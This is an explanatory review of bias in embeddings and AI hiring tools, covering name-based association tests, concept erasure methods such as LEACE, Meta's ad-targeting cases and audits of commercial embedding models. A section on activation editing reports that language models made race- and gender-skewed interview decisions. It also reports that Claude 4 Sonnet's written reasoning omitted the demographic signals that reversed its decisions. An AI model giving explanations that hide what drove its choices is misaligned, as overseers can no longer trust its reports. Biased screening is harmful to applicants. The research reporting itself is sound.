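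Tests for racial associations depend heavily on which names represent each group. *Anchoring race* (2026) compared ways of constructing a race dimension, which is the average vector of one group's names minus that of another's. Sub-Saharan African and European names gave more stable dimensions than the alternatives. American names, which most earlier tests used, generalized less well.

Ohamadike, Durrheim and Primus (2026), in *Whose Centre Holds?*, then asked whether everyday words lie midway between the two ends of such a dimension. Sociologists have long argued that whiteness is often an unstated norm, so writers mention race mainly when someone is not white. If so, everyday words might lie closer to the white end whatever they mean. The researchers placed 180 everyday words, chosen for having no obvious racial association, on African–European dimensions in three embeddings. With no skew,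 the words would have centred on zero.

In an embedding of Wikipedia and news text, at least 99% of the words fell on the white side, at an average position between −0.24 and −0.31. In embeddings of South African news and Google News, the average was only about −0.04. When the researchers switched to rare words, the skew remained in the first embedding, almost vanished in the South African one and reversed slightly for most sets of names in the Google one. The result is therefore strong only for the first embedding. The word list is also somewhat unreliable, because the five people who rated the words for neutrality hardly agreed with one another.

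If a skew like this shifts every word towards the white end by the same amount, it cancels out of the WEAT, which subtracts one set of words from another. It still distorts the result when a researcher judges bias from the position of a single word. Despite the criticisms, there is little doubt that embeddings contain associations with race and gender, since these appear with different corpora, training methods and word lists. But the criticisms do undermine any particular number as a measure of how biased an embedding is.

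### More features than coordinates

An embedding has to fit gender, occupation, hobbies and everything else in a text into a vector with a limited number of coordinates. In the simplest account, each feature has its own direction, and the vector for a text is the sum of the directions of the features present. The number of directions at right angles to one another can't exceed the number of coordinates. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to store more features than they had coordinates and recorded how the networks did it.

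Three features can be placed in two dimensions at 120 degrees to one another. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement as an example. Tax law could be (0.5, 0.87), welding (0.5, −0.87) and midwifery (−1, 0). Reading a feature from a vector means taking the dot product with the feature's direction. A résumé that mentions only tax law has the vector (0.5, 0.87). Reading tax law gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, as it should. Reading welding gives 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, and reading midwifery also gives −0.5, although the résumé mentions neither. This is called interference.

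A network can deal with this by treating negative readings as zero, provided only one feature is present. If a résumé mentions both tax law and welding, the vector is (1, 0) and each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. If it mentions all three features, the vector is (0, 0) and each reads as zero. The arrangement therefore suits features that rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues found that when features were common, a network with two dimensions stored the two most important out of five and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

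Larger vectors have much more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. The overlaps between them are then small but numerous. A cosine score doesn't set negative readings to zero, so any overlap left in the final vectors directly affects the ranking.

Elhage and colleagues used artificial features, most of them unrelated to one another. Features of real text are related, and Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found that this changes how a network arranges them. They listed which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of a set of Wikipedia passages, and trained a network to compress each list and then reconstruct it. Words that occurred together ended up with overlapping directions, which helped the network reconstruct the list. The presence of "December", for example,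 contributed to the reconstruction of "Christmas". The months formed a circle in calendar order. Words with related meanings clustered most clearly when the network had to compress the list to 200 numbers, and less clearly with 800.

Ivanov and colleagues distinguish incidental overlaps, which are accidents of packing, from structural ones, which reflect which words occur together. An overlap between "nurse" and female names is presumably structural. If so, it helps the network reconstruct its training text, and training will tend to preserve it. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) suggests that the same holds in language models. Turning one feature up or down also shifts others, and its authors suspect that forcing related features to right angles would distort what they represent.

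All of this is clearest in small networks. Elhage and colleagues themselves thought it very unclear how much carries over to large ones.

### Race in medical images

The makers of a word embedding could have guessed that it would pick up gender, but radiologists widely believed that nobody could tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, using hundreds of thousands of images from several hospitals and public collections.

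A network's AUC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen member of a group higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The networks' AUC was between 0.91 and 0.98 on chest X-rays from collections they had not trained on, and 0.81 on mammograms.

The researchers then looked for an explanation. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, breast density with 0.54, and a patient's diagnoses with at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and build together reached only 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the image, where bone shows, made little difference, and one-ninth of an X-ray was usually almost as good as the whole. After one kind of filtering, a network could still predict race from images that the radiologists on the team could not recognise as X-rays.

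When the training data had the same mix of diseases for each group, the AUC was 0.75, which fits less well with the paper's other results. Disease may contribute more than the other tests suggest, or the network may have had fewer images to learn from.

*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports a different result for heart ultrasound. Networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos but were much worse at predicting race, and they did not carry over well from one hospital to another. Their limited success with race seemed to come from other characteristics that differ between racial groups. But Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn race or ethnicity from nothing but vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure. It seems, then, that researchers have to test each kind of medical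 data to find out whether it reveals race.

Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to find race. Their result proves that the information is in the images, but a network trained to find pneumonia may or may not pick it up and use it. They suggest that existing systems do use it, because earlier studies had found that diagnostic networks made more errors for some racial groups, but their own experiments did not test this. The finding shows that experts can be wrong about what data contains, so a developer who removes everything that looks like a sign of race may leave many others behind.

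### Combined groups

Researchers who test for sex and race separately can miss an association with people who belong to two groups at once. Suppose that a word such as "unqualified" occurs near mentions of four groups this often, and that the text mentions each group equally often:

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Black | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 40 | 40 | 80 |

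Tests for sex and for race each compare 40 occurrences of the word with 40 and find no difference. Yet the word occurs three times as often near Black women as near white women or Black men. Training uses the individual counts rather than these totals. A name such as Latoya has its own neighbouring words, so its vector may differ from what one would predict by adding an average effect for women's names to an average effect for Black people's names.

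*Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases* (2020), by Wei Guo and Aylin Caliskan, calls an association "emergent" if a combined group has it but neither component group does. Guo and Caliskan worked with models that give a word a different vector in each sentence, so they measured a distribution of effect sizes across many contexts. Lepori (2020), in *Unequal Representations*, found biases against Black women in both GloVe and BERT, an early context-sensitive language model. Lepori also warns that looking for known stereotypes is an indirect test, because an embedding can treat a combined group differently without reproducing any recognized stereotype.

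A cutoff can create a combined effect even when the reductions in score just add up. Suppose a woman's name lowers a résumé's similarity score by 0.01, a Black person's name does the same, and an applicant would otherwise score 0.015 above the cutoff for reaching the recruiter. Either reduction alone leaves the applicant above the cutoff, but together they lower the score by 0.02, so among applicants at that level only Black women are excluded.

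The number of combinations grows quickly as testers add age, religion or disability, and testers have to think of a group before they can test for it. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) gives the example of an American expert who doesn't consider caste and so misses a bias against certain Indian surnames. It proposes a program that groups names by their vectors and searches for words that lie unusually close to each group. Crowd workers confirmed that most of the associations the program listed matched human stereotypes, including some about religion and age. But such a program can only examine names that occur often enough in the text to have usable vectors.

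## Does removing a protected characteristic stop an embedding from carrying it?

An embedding usually still carries a protected characteristic after attempts to remove it. Deleting names and pronouns from a résumé, or subtracting a gender direction from its vector, makes gender harder to recover, but a probe (a small classifier trained to recover one fact from a representation) can often still find it. Some recent methods come close to complete removal on particular datasets. Testing whether a system uses the information its embedding carries requires a different kind of experiment.

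### Deleting words from the text

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) tested nine embedding models on 24,000 synthetic applicant profiles. Each profile has a short biography in two versions, the original and one with names, pronouns and titles removed. The researchers trained a network to predict gender on 19,200 of the profiles and tested it on the other 4,800, where guessing would be right about half the time.

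Depending on the embedding model, the network was right 96.9% to 99.5% of the time with the original biographies and still 74.5% to 80.2% of the time with the scrubbed ones. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large gave the highest figure both times. The network also received a few structured scores for things like education and experience, so the biographies may not account for all of its accuracy.

Ordinary words can reveal gender. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined anonymized, gender-neutralized German résumés written by language models. A classifier that used only word frequencies predicted gender with an average accuracy of 67% for résumés from Qwen 8B, 83% for those from ChatGPT and 88% for those from Gemini. It relied on a small, stable set of words, none of them explicitly gendered. The résumés revealed ethnicity only weakly. These word choices may reflect how language models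 write about men and women, rather than how applicants write about themselves.

### Training against a gender classifier

Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys also tried adversarial training, in which one part of a network learns to defeat another. Shared layers turn the embedding and the structured scores into a new representation. From this, one branch predicts the applicant's suitability and another predicts gender. Training minimizes

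$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{score}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{gender}}$$

where the two terms are the branches' errors and λ sets how much the gender term counts. Normally this would make the shared layers better at both tasks. To prevent that, the designers put a gradient reversal layer in front of the gender branch. It passes numbers forward unchanged but multiplies the corrections that come back by −1. If increasing some weight in the shared layers would make gender easier to predict, training now decreases it. The gender branch keeps learning to find gender, and the shared layers keep changing to hide it.

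The researchers trained their networks on suitability scores with a deliberate gender bias, since an employer's past decisions may well be biased. They kept a set of unbiased scores for checking the results. They then counted how many of the 100 best candidates by the unbiased scores also appeared in each network's own top 100. Their percentages correspond to 49 men and 51 women. The results for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, one of the most heavily used models, were:

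| Training | Men found (of 49) | Women found (of 51) |
|---|---|---|
| Original biographies | 46 | 21 |
| Original, with adversarial training | 47 | 31 |
| Scrubbed biographies | 38 | 35 |
| Scrubbed, with adversarial training | 45 | 34 |

With the original biographies, adversarial training narrowed the gap between men and women for all nine models. Scrubbing alone narrowed it more than adversarial training did for eight of them. Adding adversarial training to scrubbing narrowed the gap for five models and widened it for four, though the models usually found more of the best candidates overall. One candidate accounts for about two percentage points, so the smaller differences may be noise.

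Adversarial training left the embeddings unchanged because the researchers computed them beforehand and trained only the layers after them. An employer that did the same would still have the gender information in its stored vectors, where another program could use it.

### Facebook's Special Ad Audiences

Facebook removed protected characteristics from the inputs to a version of its ad-targeting tool. The original tool, Lookalike Audiences, took a list of people from an advertiser and found other users who shared "common qualities" with them. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued in 2018 over discrimination in housing advertising. In a 2019 settlement, Facebook agreed to use a different version, Special Ad Audiences, for housing, job and credit advertisements. It ignored users' age, gender, relationship status, religious and political views, school and zip code, among other fields.

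Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, gave both tools lists of voters whose characteristics they knew from public records, and ran the same advertisement to the resulting audiences. When everyone on the list was a woman, the advertisement reached an audience that was 96.1% women with Lookalike and 91.2% women with Special Ad. The two tools also produced similar results for age.

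Facebook does not report the race of the people an advertisement reaches, so the researchers measured how much each audience overlapped with large lists of Black and white voters in North Carolina. A Special Ad audience built from 10,000 Black voters contained 62.3% of the Black list and 12.3% of the white list. One built from white voters contained 10.4% of the Black list and 35.8% of the white list. Most people in these audiences were on neither list, so the evidence on race is only suggestive.

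The researchers then acted as an employer looking for people similar to its current staff, using a list of Facebook's own employees. Their job advertisement reached an audience that was 88% men, compared with 54% when they used a list of random users. The data on users' online behaviour was enough to reproduce most of the skew. Sapiezynski and colleagues did not accuse Facebook of building the tool incorrectly or breaking the settlement.

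In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, Facebook's owner, in what the Justice Department called its first case challenging algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. Meta settled and, according to the Justice Department's page on the case, stopped using Special Ad Audiences for housing advertisements and paid $115,054, the maximum penalty. Reuters (2022) reported that Meta denied wrongdoing.

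Meta also had to build a replacement, the Variance Reduction System, which measures who sees an advertisement and corrects the balance while it runs. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains how the variance is calculated. If men and women should each account for half of an advertisement's views, but women account for 60%, the variance is 10%. To reduce the variance, the system changes Meta's bids for further views. In January 2023 the Justice Department announced that, by the end of that year, Meta had to keep the variance to 10% or less for 91.7% of housing advertisements when measured by sex, and for 81.0% when measured by estimated race.

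Meta uses the gender that users report and estimates race from surname and zip code. The component that raises or lowers bids receives an embedding of the user and the latest variance measurement, but not the individual user's gender or estimated race. It can shift views from one group to another only if the embedding carries information related to group membership, so the system depends on the kind of leakage that defeated Special Ad Audiences.

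Imana and colleagues ran pairs of identical advertisements with and without Meta's system. The system reduced variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so a fixed budget reached fewer people. They tested another method that reached more people in every group at a lower cost, so the extra cost comes from Meta's design and can be avoided while still reducing the skew.

### Subtracting a direction

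Engineers can also edit the vectors directly. Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found the gender direction from pairs such as "daughter" and "son", subtracted it from words that are not gendered by definition. If $g$ is the gender direction, scaled to length 1, the edited vector is

$$v'=v-(v\cdot g)\,g$$

The formula removes exactly the part of $v$ that lies along $g$. In an invented example, let the gender direction $g$ be (0.6, 0.8, 0), "nurse" (0.6, 0.8, 1), "receptionist" (0.3, 0.4, 1) and "engineer" (−0.6, −0.8, −1). For "nurse" the dot product is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so the edited vector is (0, 0, 1). "Receptionist" also becomes (0, 0, 1), and "engineer" becomes (0, 0, −1). All three now have no component along $g$, but the third coordinate still separates the two stereotypically female jobs from the male one.

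In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found the same pattern in the embedding that Bolukbasi and colleagues had edited. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words by the original measure, leaving out words such as "mother", and had a program sort them into two clusters by similarity. The clusters matched the words' original gender 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the edit. They also trained a non-linear classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. It identified the original gender correctly 88.9% of the time, compared with 98.3% before the edit.

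These were the most strongly gendered words in the vocabulary, so the figures for more typical words would probably be lower. Some of the clustering may also come from subject matter, since the female words included "breastfeeding" and "sew" and the male ones "teammates" and "knee surgery". Still, Gonen and Goldberg warn that a hiring classifier trained on biased past decisions could learn to favour men from such cues without being given the applicants' gender.

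### Making the group averages equal

*LEACE* (2023) introduced a method with a mathematical guarantee against linear classifiers, which multiply each coordinate by a weight and add up the results. Such a classifier can learn nothing about group membership if, and only if, every group has the same average vector. The "if" part holds because, with the usual (convex) measures of error, a linear classifier's average error on a group is at least as large as its error on the group's average vector. If the groups share one average, the classifier can therefore do no better than it would by giving everyone the same answer.

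LEACE makes the averages equal with the formula

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}P\,W\,(x-\mu)$$

Here μ is the average of all the vectors. $W$ rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction, $P$ picks out the part correlated with group membership, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. LEACE changes the vectors less than any other edit of this general form that equalizes the groups' averages. With two groups, it removes a single direction.

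If an employer ranked résumés by their dot product with an advertisement's vector, the edit would give men and women the same average score for any advertisement, because the dot product is linear. This holds only if the applicants resemble the people whose data the engineers used to fit the edit, and if the software does not rescale the vectors afterwards.

But equal averages do not guarantee equal chances. Suppose every woman scores 0.5, while half the men score 0.4 and the other half score 0.6. Both groups average 0.5, but a cutoff of 0.55 lets through only men. A non-linear rule can also identify everyone's gender in this example, because every woman scores 0.5 and no man does.

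Non-linear models can still find a lot of information about a protected characteristic in real embeddings after LEACE has been applied. *TEMPER* (2026) tested this on embeddings used for face recognition. After LEACE, a linear classifier predicted gender with only 48% accuracy, no better than chance, but a neural network reached 96%. For ethnicity, with four groups, the linear classifier reached 26% and the neural network 89.5%. Reducing the vectors from 512 numbers to 22 before applying LEACE lowered the network's accuracy on gender to 55.5%. But the share of genuine matches that the face-recognition system accepted, at a fixed rate of false matches, fell from 97.6% to 80.9%.

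The LEACE paper conjectures that, in general, no practical edit can hide a concept from every non-linear model without damaging the rest of the embedding. More recent methods have still made progress. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports removing gender almost completely from GloVe word vectors. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested its method on short professional biographies, where always guessing the more common gender is right 53.7% of the time. After erasure, three kinds of non-linear probe predicted gender only 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points better than that, and could still predict professions with 73% to 75% accuracy. These are strong results, but they cover only the probes the researchers tried, and a different probe might still detect gender.

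### Editing a language model as it runs

Some employers ask a language model whether to interview a candidate, instead of comparing embeddings. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, edited such models' activations, the learned representations they compute at each layer as they process text.

The researchers first tested instructions telling the models not to discriminate, which worked in simple tests. When they added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12%. For Mistral Small 24B, the racial difference rose from 2% to 11%. The differences always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

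To find a race direction, the researchers averaged a model's activations over texts about Black people and over otherwise similar texts about white people. They took the difference between the averages, divided each coordinate by its spread and scaled the result to length 1. Calling this direction $u$, they changed each activation $v$ to

$$v'=v-(v\cdot u-b)\,u$$

where $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along $u$. If those positions are 3 and 5, every activation moves to 4. The subtraction formula for word vectors would move them all to 0, which may be far from any value the model normally produces. In early trials, setting the positions to zero badly damaged the Gemma-3 models.

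The researchers did the same for gender and applied both edits at every layer. The differences in interview rates fell below 1% in most tests and below 2.5% in all of them. The models' scores on a general-knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. The edit also worked when the only sign of race was membership of a college's alumni network. Without the edit, the models favoured candidates linked to Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over candidates linked to Georgetown and Emory.

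The tests covered only two racial groups and two genders, and usually left out detailed job descriptions. An employer also cannot make this kind of edit to a model it reaches only through a provider's service, because the edit requires access to the model's internals.

### Carrying information and using it

A probe that recovers gender from an embedding shows that the embedding contains that information, but a system built on the embedding might not use it. To find out, researchers have to change the information and see whether the output changes, as Joe Collier did with the St George's program.

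Karvonen and Marks's edit is the same kind of experiment, done inside a model. The colleges they compared may differ in prestige as well as racial makeup, so the gap in interview rates does not by itself prove that the models were responding to race. But they had derived the race direction from texts unrelated to these colleges, and neutralizing it removed most of the gap, which is good evidence that the models were using race. In settings without bias, the edit changed average acceptance rates by at most 1.8%, so it was not just disrupting the models' decisions.

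The models' explanations did not reveal that demographic signals had affected their decisions. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which changing the demographic signal had reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision. The model's written reasoning did not mention race or gender for any of them.

Any edit may damage a model, so a good experiment compares each edit with a random one of the same size. The LEACE paper did this for parts of speech in the language model LLaMA 7B. Removing a random set of directions left the model's prediction error at 0.69 bits per byte of text. Removing the part-of-speech information raised it to 1.73, which shows that the model relies heavily on that information. A less precise method raised the error to 3.24, so an imprecise edit can make a model seem to rely on information more than it does.

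How much information a probe finds is a poor guide to how much a system uses. In an older model, BERT, probes recover parts of speech best from the earlier layers, but removing that information did the most harm in layer 11. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys's results for scrubbed biographies show a similar mismatch. Gender was easiest to predict from the embeddings of OpenAI's larger model and hardest from those of fastText, an older model with one vector per word. Yet the share of the best men who were found and the share of the best women who were found differed by 15 percentage points for OpenAI's model and 19 for fastText.

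A system can also learn to use information that an edit leaves behind. In another experiment, the LEACE paper removed gender from BERT embeddings of biographies and measured how accurately a classifier recognized men and women in each profession. The typical gap between the sexes fell from 0.198 to 0.084, so the classifier had been using gender, though its overall accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when the researchers retrained the classifier on the edited embeddings, the gap rose to 0.158. An employer that edits its embeddings and then trains a new ranking model on them could therefore lose much of the benefit.

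### What removal can destroy or hide

Removing a characteristic can also remove information that a system legitimately needs. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, considered a hospital that shares embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can detect collapsed lungs. The hospital wants to hide which patients have a chest tube, because a tube reveals past treatment. But doctors often treat collapsed lungs with tubes. In the study's data, 88% of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

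Suppose a perfect detector scores every collapsed lung 1 and every other image 0. Its average score is 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for images without. LEACE forces these averages to be equal. A linear detector must then either stop telling the diagnoses apart or score patients with the same diagnosis differently depending on whether they have a tube. He and colleagues proved that this conflict arises whenever the hidden characteristic is associated with the task. In their test, LEACE reduced a linear detector's AUC from 0.907 to 0.731. A neural network's AUC fell only from 0.918 to 0.897, so most of the information was still available to non-linear models.

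An employer hiring nurses would face a similar problem. If most applicants with nursing qualifications are women, an edit that removes gender may also make those qualifications harder to detect.

He and colleagues also found that common audits can miss what an edit leaves behind. After LEACE, a linear probe on the data used to fit the edit had an AUC of exactly 0.5, but LEACE guarantees that result, so it is not evidence that the edit removed anything more. A stronger attack on the embeddings also seemed to show that the edit had worked, because it predicted tubes less well than the diagnosis alone would. But among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker could still predict who had a tube with an AUC of 0.771. After another removal method, designed for medical embeddings, a neural network made this prediction better than it had from the unedited embeddings.

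He and colleagues' version of LEACE removes only the differences between patients with the same diagnosis. It brought the linear detector back to 0.865 with no more leakage than ordinary LEACE. In a second test, on pairs of facial attributes that were mostly weakly associated, the improvement was not statistically significant. This version is therefore mainly useful when the characteristic and the task are closely linked. Like ordinary LEACE, it requires the hospital to know which patients have tubes.

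An employer likewise needs to know applicants' sex and race to fit this kind of edit. If it deletes these characteristics from all its records, it also loses a way to detect any discrimination that remains. It can instead keep them in a separate audit file that the ranking software cannot read.

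## Can designers predict whom an embedding will rank highest?

Designers can predict that changing the name on a résumé will change some rankings, but they cannot reliably predict which group will gain, or by how much, without testing the model. In audits of embedding models, the favoured group has varied with the model, the language and the choice of names.

The similarity score itself can make rankings harder to predict. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes an embedding model followed by cosine similarity as the core of modern systems for matching candidates to jobs. But cosine similarity is informative only if training determines the angles between the vectors, and some training methods leave those angles undetermined.

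### A cosine that training does not settle

Suppose a recruitment site learns a vector for each recruiter and each candidate from records of who contacted whom. Training adjusts the vectors until the dot product of a recruiter's vector and a candidate's vector predicts the recruiter's interest in that candidate. The site then uses the same vectors when a recruiter asks for people similar to a candidate they like, ranking the other candidates by their cosine similarity to that one.

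If the recruiter's vector is (2, 1) and candidate K's is (1, 1), the prediction for K is 2×1 + 1×1 = 3. If we multiply every candidate's first coordinate by ten and divide every recruiter's first coordinate by ten, the recruiter's vector becomes (0.2, 1) and K's becomes (10, 1). The prediction is still 0.2×10 + 1×1 = 3.

| Candidate | Original vector | Stretched vector | Predicted interest (both versions) | Original cosine with K | Stretched cosine with K |
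|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | (1, 1) | (10, 1) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| L | (1, −1) | (10, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0.98 |
| M | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.10 |

A recruiter who asks for someone like K gets M from the original vectors and L from the stretched ones. Both sets make the same predictions, so the records of who contacted whom cannot show which answer is right.

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved that some training objectives allow this. They studied matrix factorization, a family of linear models common in recommender systems. The data is a table $X$ with a row for each user and a column for each item. Training looks for two smaller tables, $A$ and $B$, such that $XAB^\top$ is close to $X$. The rows of $XA$ are the user vectors and the rows of $B$ are the item vectors. One common objective puts a penalty on the product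 of the two tables:

$$\|X-XAB^\top\|^2+\lambda\|AB^\top\|^2$$

Another puts separate penalties on the user vectors and the item vectors:

$$\|X-XAB^\top\|^2+\lambda\left(\|XA\|^2+\|B\|^2\right)$$

The squared double bars stand for the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries. The first term is the prediction error, and λ sets the strength of the penalty, which makes the model less likely to fit accidents in the data. When the penalty is on the product, $A$ and $B$ only appear multiplied together, so stretching one and shrinking the other to match changes nothing. Separate penalties depend on the size of each matrix. In the example, stretching raises the candidates' sum of squares from 5 to 203 and lowers the recruiter's only from 5 to 1.04, so training would not settle on the stretched version.

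The objective that leaves the scale free often predicts new data better, so designers have a reason to choose it. But if the vectors have as many coordinates as there are items, one permitted scaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly 0. Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five clusters. Three reasonable scalings of the same trained model produced very different similarities between items. Separate penalties give a unique answer, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether it is the best measure of similarity.

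### Training on vectors of length 1

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts this mathematics but attributes the problem to a mismatch between the training objective and the score. Training that keeps every item's vector at length 1 prevents the stretching. In the example, M is (0, 1), which already has length 1, so the second coordinate can't be rescaled. K and L become (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), and stretching their first coordinate would make them too long.

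The argument requires a more varied set of items than Bouhsine's proof does. With only K and L, multiplying the first coordinate by 1.4 and the second by 0.2 would leave both vectors with length 1 but raise their cosine from 0 to 0.96. This extra requirement is unlikely to matter in a collection of thousands of items.

Contrastive training usually scales the vectors to length 1 before computing the loss, so most current text embeddings should not have this ambiguity. Bouhsine concedes that the problem remains for recommender systems trained on dot products. It also remains when someone scales the vectors only after training, because the arbitrary stretch has already changed the angles. An employer who receives vectors of length 1 cannot tell from their length whether they were scaled before the loss was computed or only after training.

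The reply shows that a cosine can be well defined, but not that it measures suitability for a job, since a well-defined angle can still depend on the applicant's name. Wilson and Caliskan tested three models that had all gone through contrastive training, and they scaled every vector to length 1 before comparing them. They still found large differences between groups.

### Eighty names on the same résumés

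Wilson and Caliskan added names to the top of their résumés, which originally had none. The surname was always Williams, which is about equally likely to belong to a Black or a white American. The first names came from four groups of 20, associated with Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Each résumé was paired with each of the 80 names, so an occupation with 20 résumés had 1,600 versions.

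For each job description, the researchers selected the 10% of résumés with the highest cosine similarity. They then used a chi-square test, which compares observed counts with expected ones, to check whether the groups appeared equally often. Three models and nine occupations gave 27 tests for each comparison. The table shows the percentage of tests with a statistically significant preference:

| Comparison | Favoured the first | Favoured the second | No significant difference |
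|---|---|---|---|
| White names and Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Men's names and women's names | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| White men and white women | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |
| Black men and Black women | 14.8% | 66.7% | 18.5% |

The models favoured men's names overall, but the last two rows show that within each race they favoured women's names more often. Both results can be true because each comparison takes the top 10% of a different pool, and the percentages show how often the tests favoured a group, not by how much. Someone who knew only the overall result for gender would have guessed wrongly about the last two rows, and a designer is unlikely to have predicted the combination.

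Employment statistics would not have predicted the rankings well either. The models favoured women's names for some occupations, including engineering, where 15.4% of US workers are women, but not for human resources, where 76.5% are. This is surprising because the associations between occupations and gender in an older word embedding closely tracked the share of women in each job. Wilson and Caliskan suggest that the models treat white and male as the default, whatever the occupation.

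The three models also differed, although all three were built on Mistral-7B. Every test that favoured Black names came from E5-mistral, and every test that favoured women's names came from GritLM. Knowing the base model was therefore not enough to predict these exceptions.

The study made more than three million comparisons, but they provide less independent evidence than that number suggests. The same 20 names per group recur throughout, so a few unusual names could affect many tests. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026) shows how misleading this can be. In a simple significance test, a difference of 0.0046 in average cosine appeared practically certain to be real, because the test assumed that hundreds of millions of similarities were independent when they all came from a few thousand biographies.

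### Common names and rare names

Wilson and Caliskan wanted to imitate the mix of names that an employer would see. There are about 5.5 times as many white Americans as Black Americans, so they chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common in text as the Black men's names. They counted the names in a public collection of 3.1 trillion word pieces because Mistral's training data is secret.

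They then repeated the test with white names that were about as common in text as the Black men's names. This reversed the result, with the models favouring Black names in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%.

Both ways of choosing names are defensible. The original set better represents real applicants, whose names are not matched for frequency. The matched set is meant to separate the effect of race from the effect of rarity, but it does so imperfectly because the replacements include Ethel, Mildred and Wilbert, which may also suggest an older applicant. With either set, a designer who wanted to predict the favoured race would have needed to know how often each name appeared in the training text.

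Even that knowledge might not have helped. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, studied how word frequency affects cosines in BERT by comparing a word's vectors in pairs of sentences. For the most frequent tenth of words, experts judged that the word had the same meaning in 54% of pairs. A cosine cutoff tuned to match such judgements classified only 25% of pairs that way. The vectors of frequent words were more spread out, which lowered the cosines between them.

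In Wilson and Caliskan's tests, white names did better when they were more common. A designer who applied the finding about single words to names would have wrongly predicted that a common name lowers a résumé's score. The two studies do not contradict each other, since one concerns single words and the other concerns whole résumés in different models.

Résumé length also mattered. When the researchers cut each résumé to a name and a job title, the share of tests with a significant gender difference rose from 63% to 85.2%. A designer might have expected larger differences, because a name makes up more of a short text, but it was less obvious that the whole increase would come from tests that favoured women's names.

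### Four commercial models

In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested four commercial embedding models, two from OpenAI, one from Cohere and one from Mistral. They used 525 résumés written by a language model and 1,175 from a public collection, with 154 real job postings. Each of the same four groups had 100 names, again with the surname Williams. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are for the résumés the language model wrote.

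The researchers pooled all the versions of the résumés and looked at the top 10%. Under Cohere's embed-english-v3.0, white women were the largest group 48% of the time and Black men 4% of the time. Under Mistral's mistral-embed, white men were the largest group 73% of the time and white women 5%. An employer that switched from Cohere's model to Mistral's could therefore have gone from favouring white women to favouring white men. The researchers could not explain the difference without details of how the companies had trained the models.

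Most of these imbalances were too small to detect in a single job posting. On average, the mix of groups differed significantly from an even one for 3.7% of postings. The figure was 30.7% when the researchers combined the postings for each occupation, which gave the test more data and let it detect smaller differences. An employer that checked one posting at a time could easily miss a pattern across hundreds of them.

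Seshadri and colleagues also measured "exclusion". They took the five highest-ranked résumés for a job, changed the name on each to one associated with a different sex or race, and found that an average of 45.75% fell out of the top five. With a shortlist of 100, every model still excluded more than 12%. OpenAI's two models had the highest exclusion and Cohere's had the lowest. Two of the four researchers worked at Cohere, though they also found that its model had the least even mix of groups among the top résumés.

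The effect depended on the direction of the change. With mistral-embed, 63% of the top five résumés dropped out when a woman's name replaced a man's, compared with 28% when a man's name replaced a woman's. With the other three models, more dropped out when a man's name replaced a woman's. Those three also excluded more résumés when a Black name replaced a white one than the other way round, while mistral-embed did the opposite.

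### Typos and line breaks

The 45.75% figure does not by itself measure discrimination, because the résumés were already in the top five and almost any change to their scores would push some of them out. To test how much the group associated with a name mattered, Seshadri and colleagues also replaced names with similarly common ones from the same group, such as one white woman's name with another. Résumés were excluded about as often as when the new name indicated a different group.

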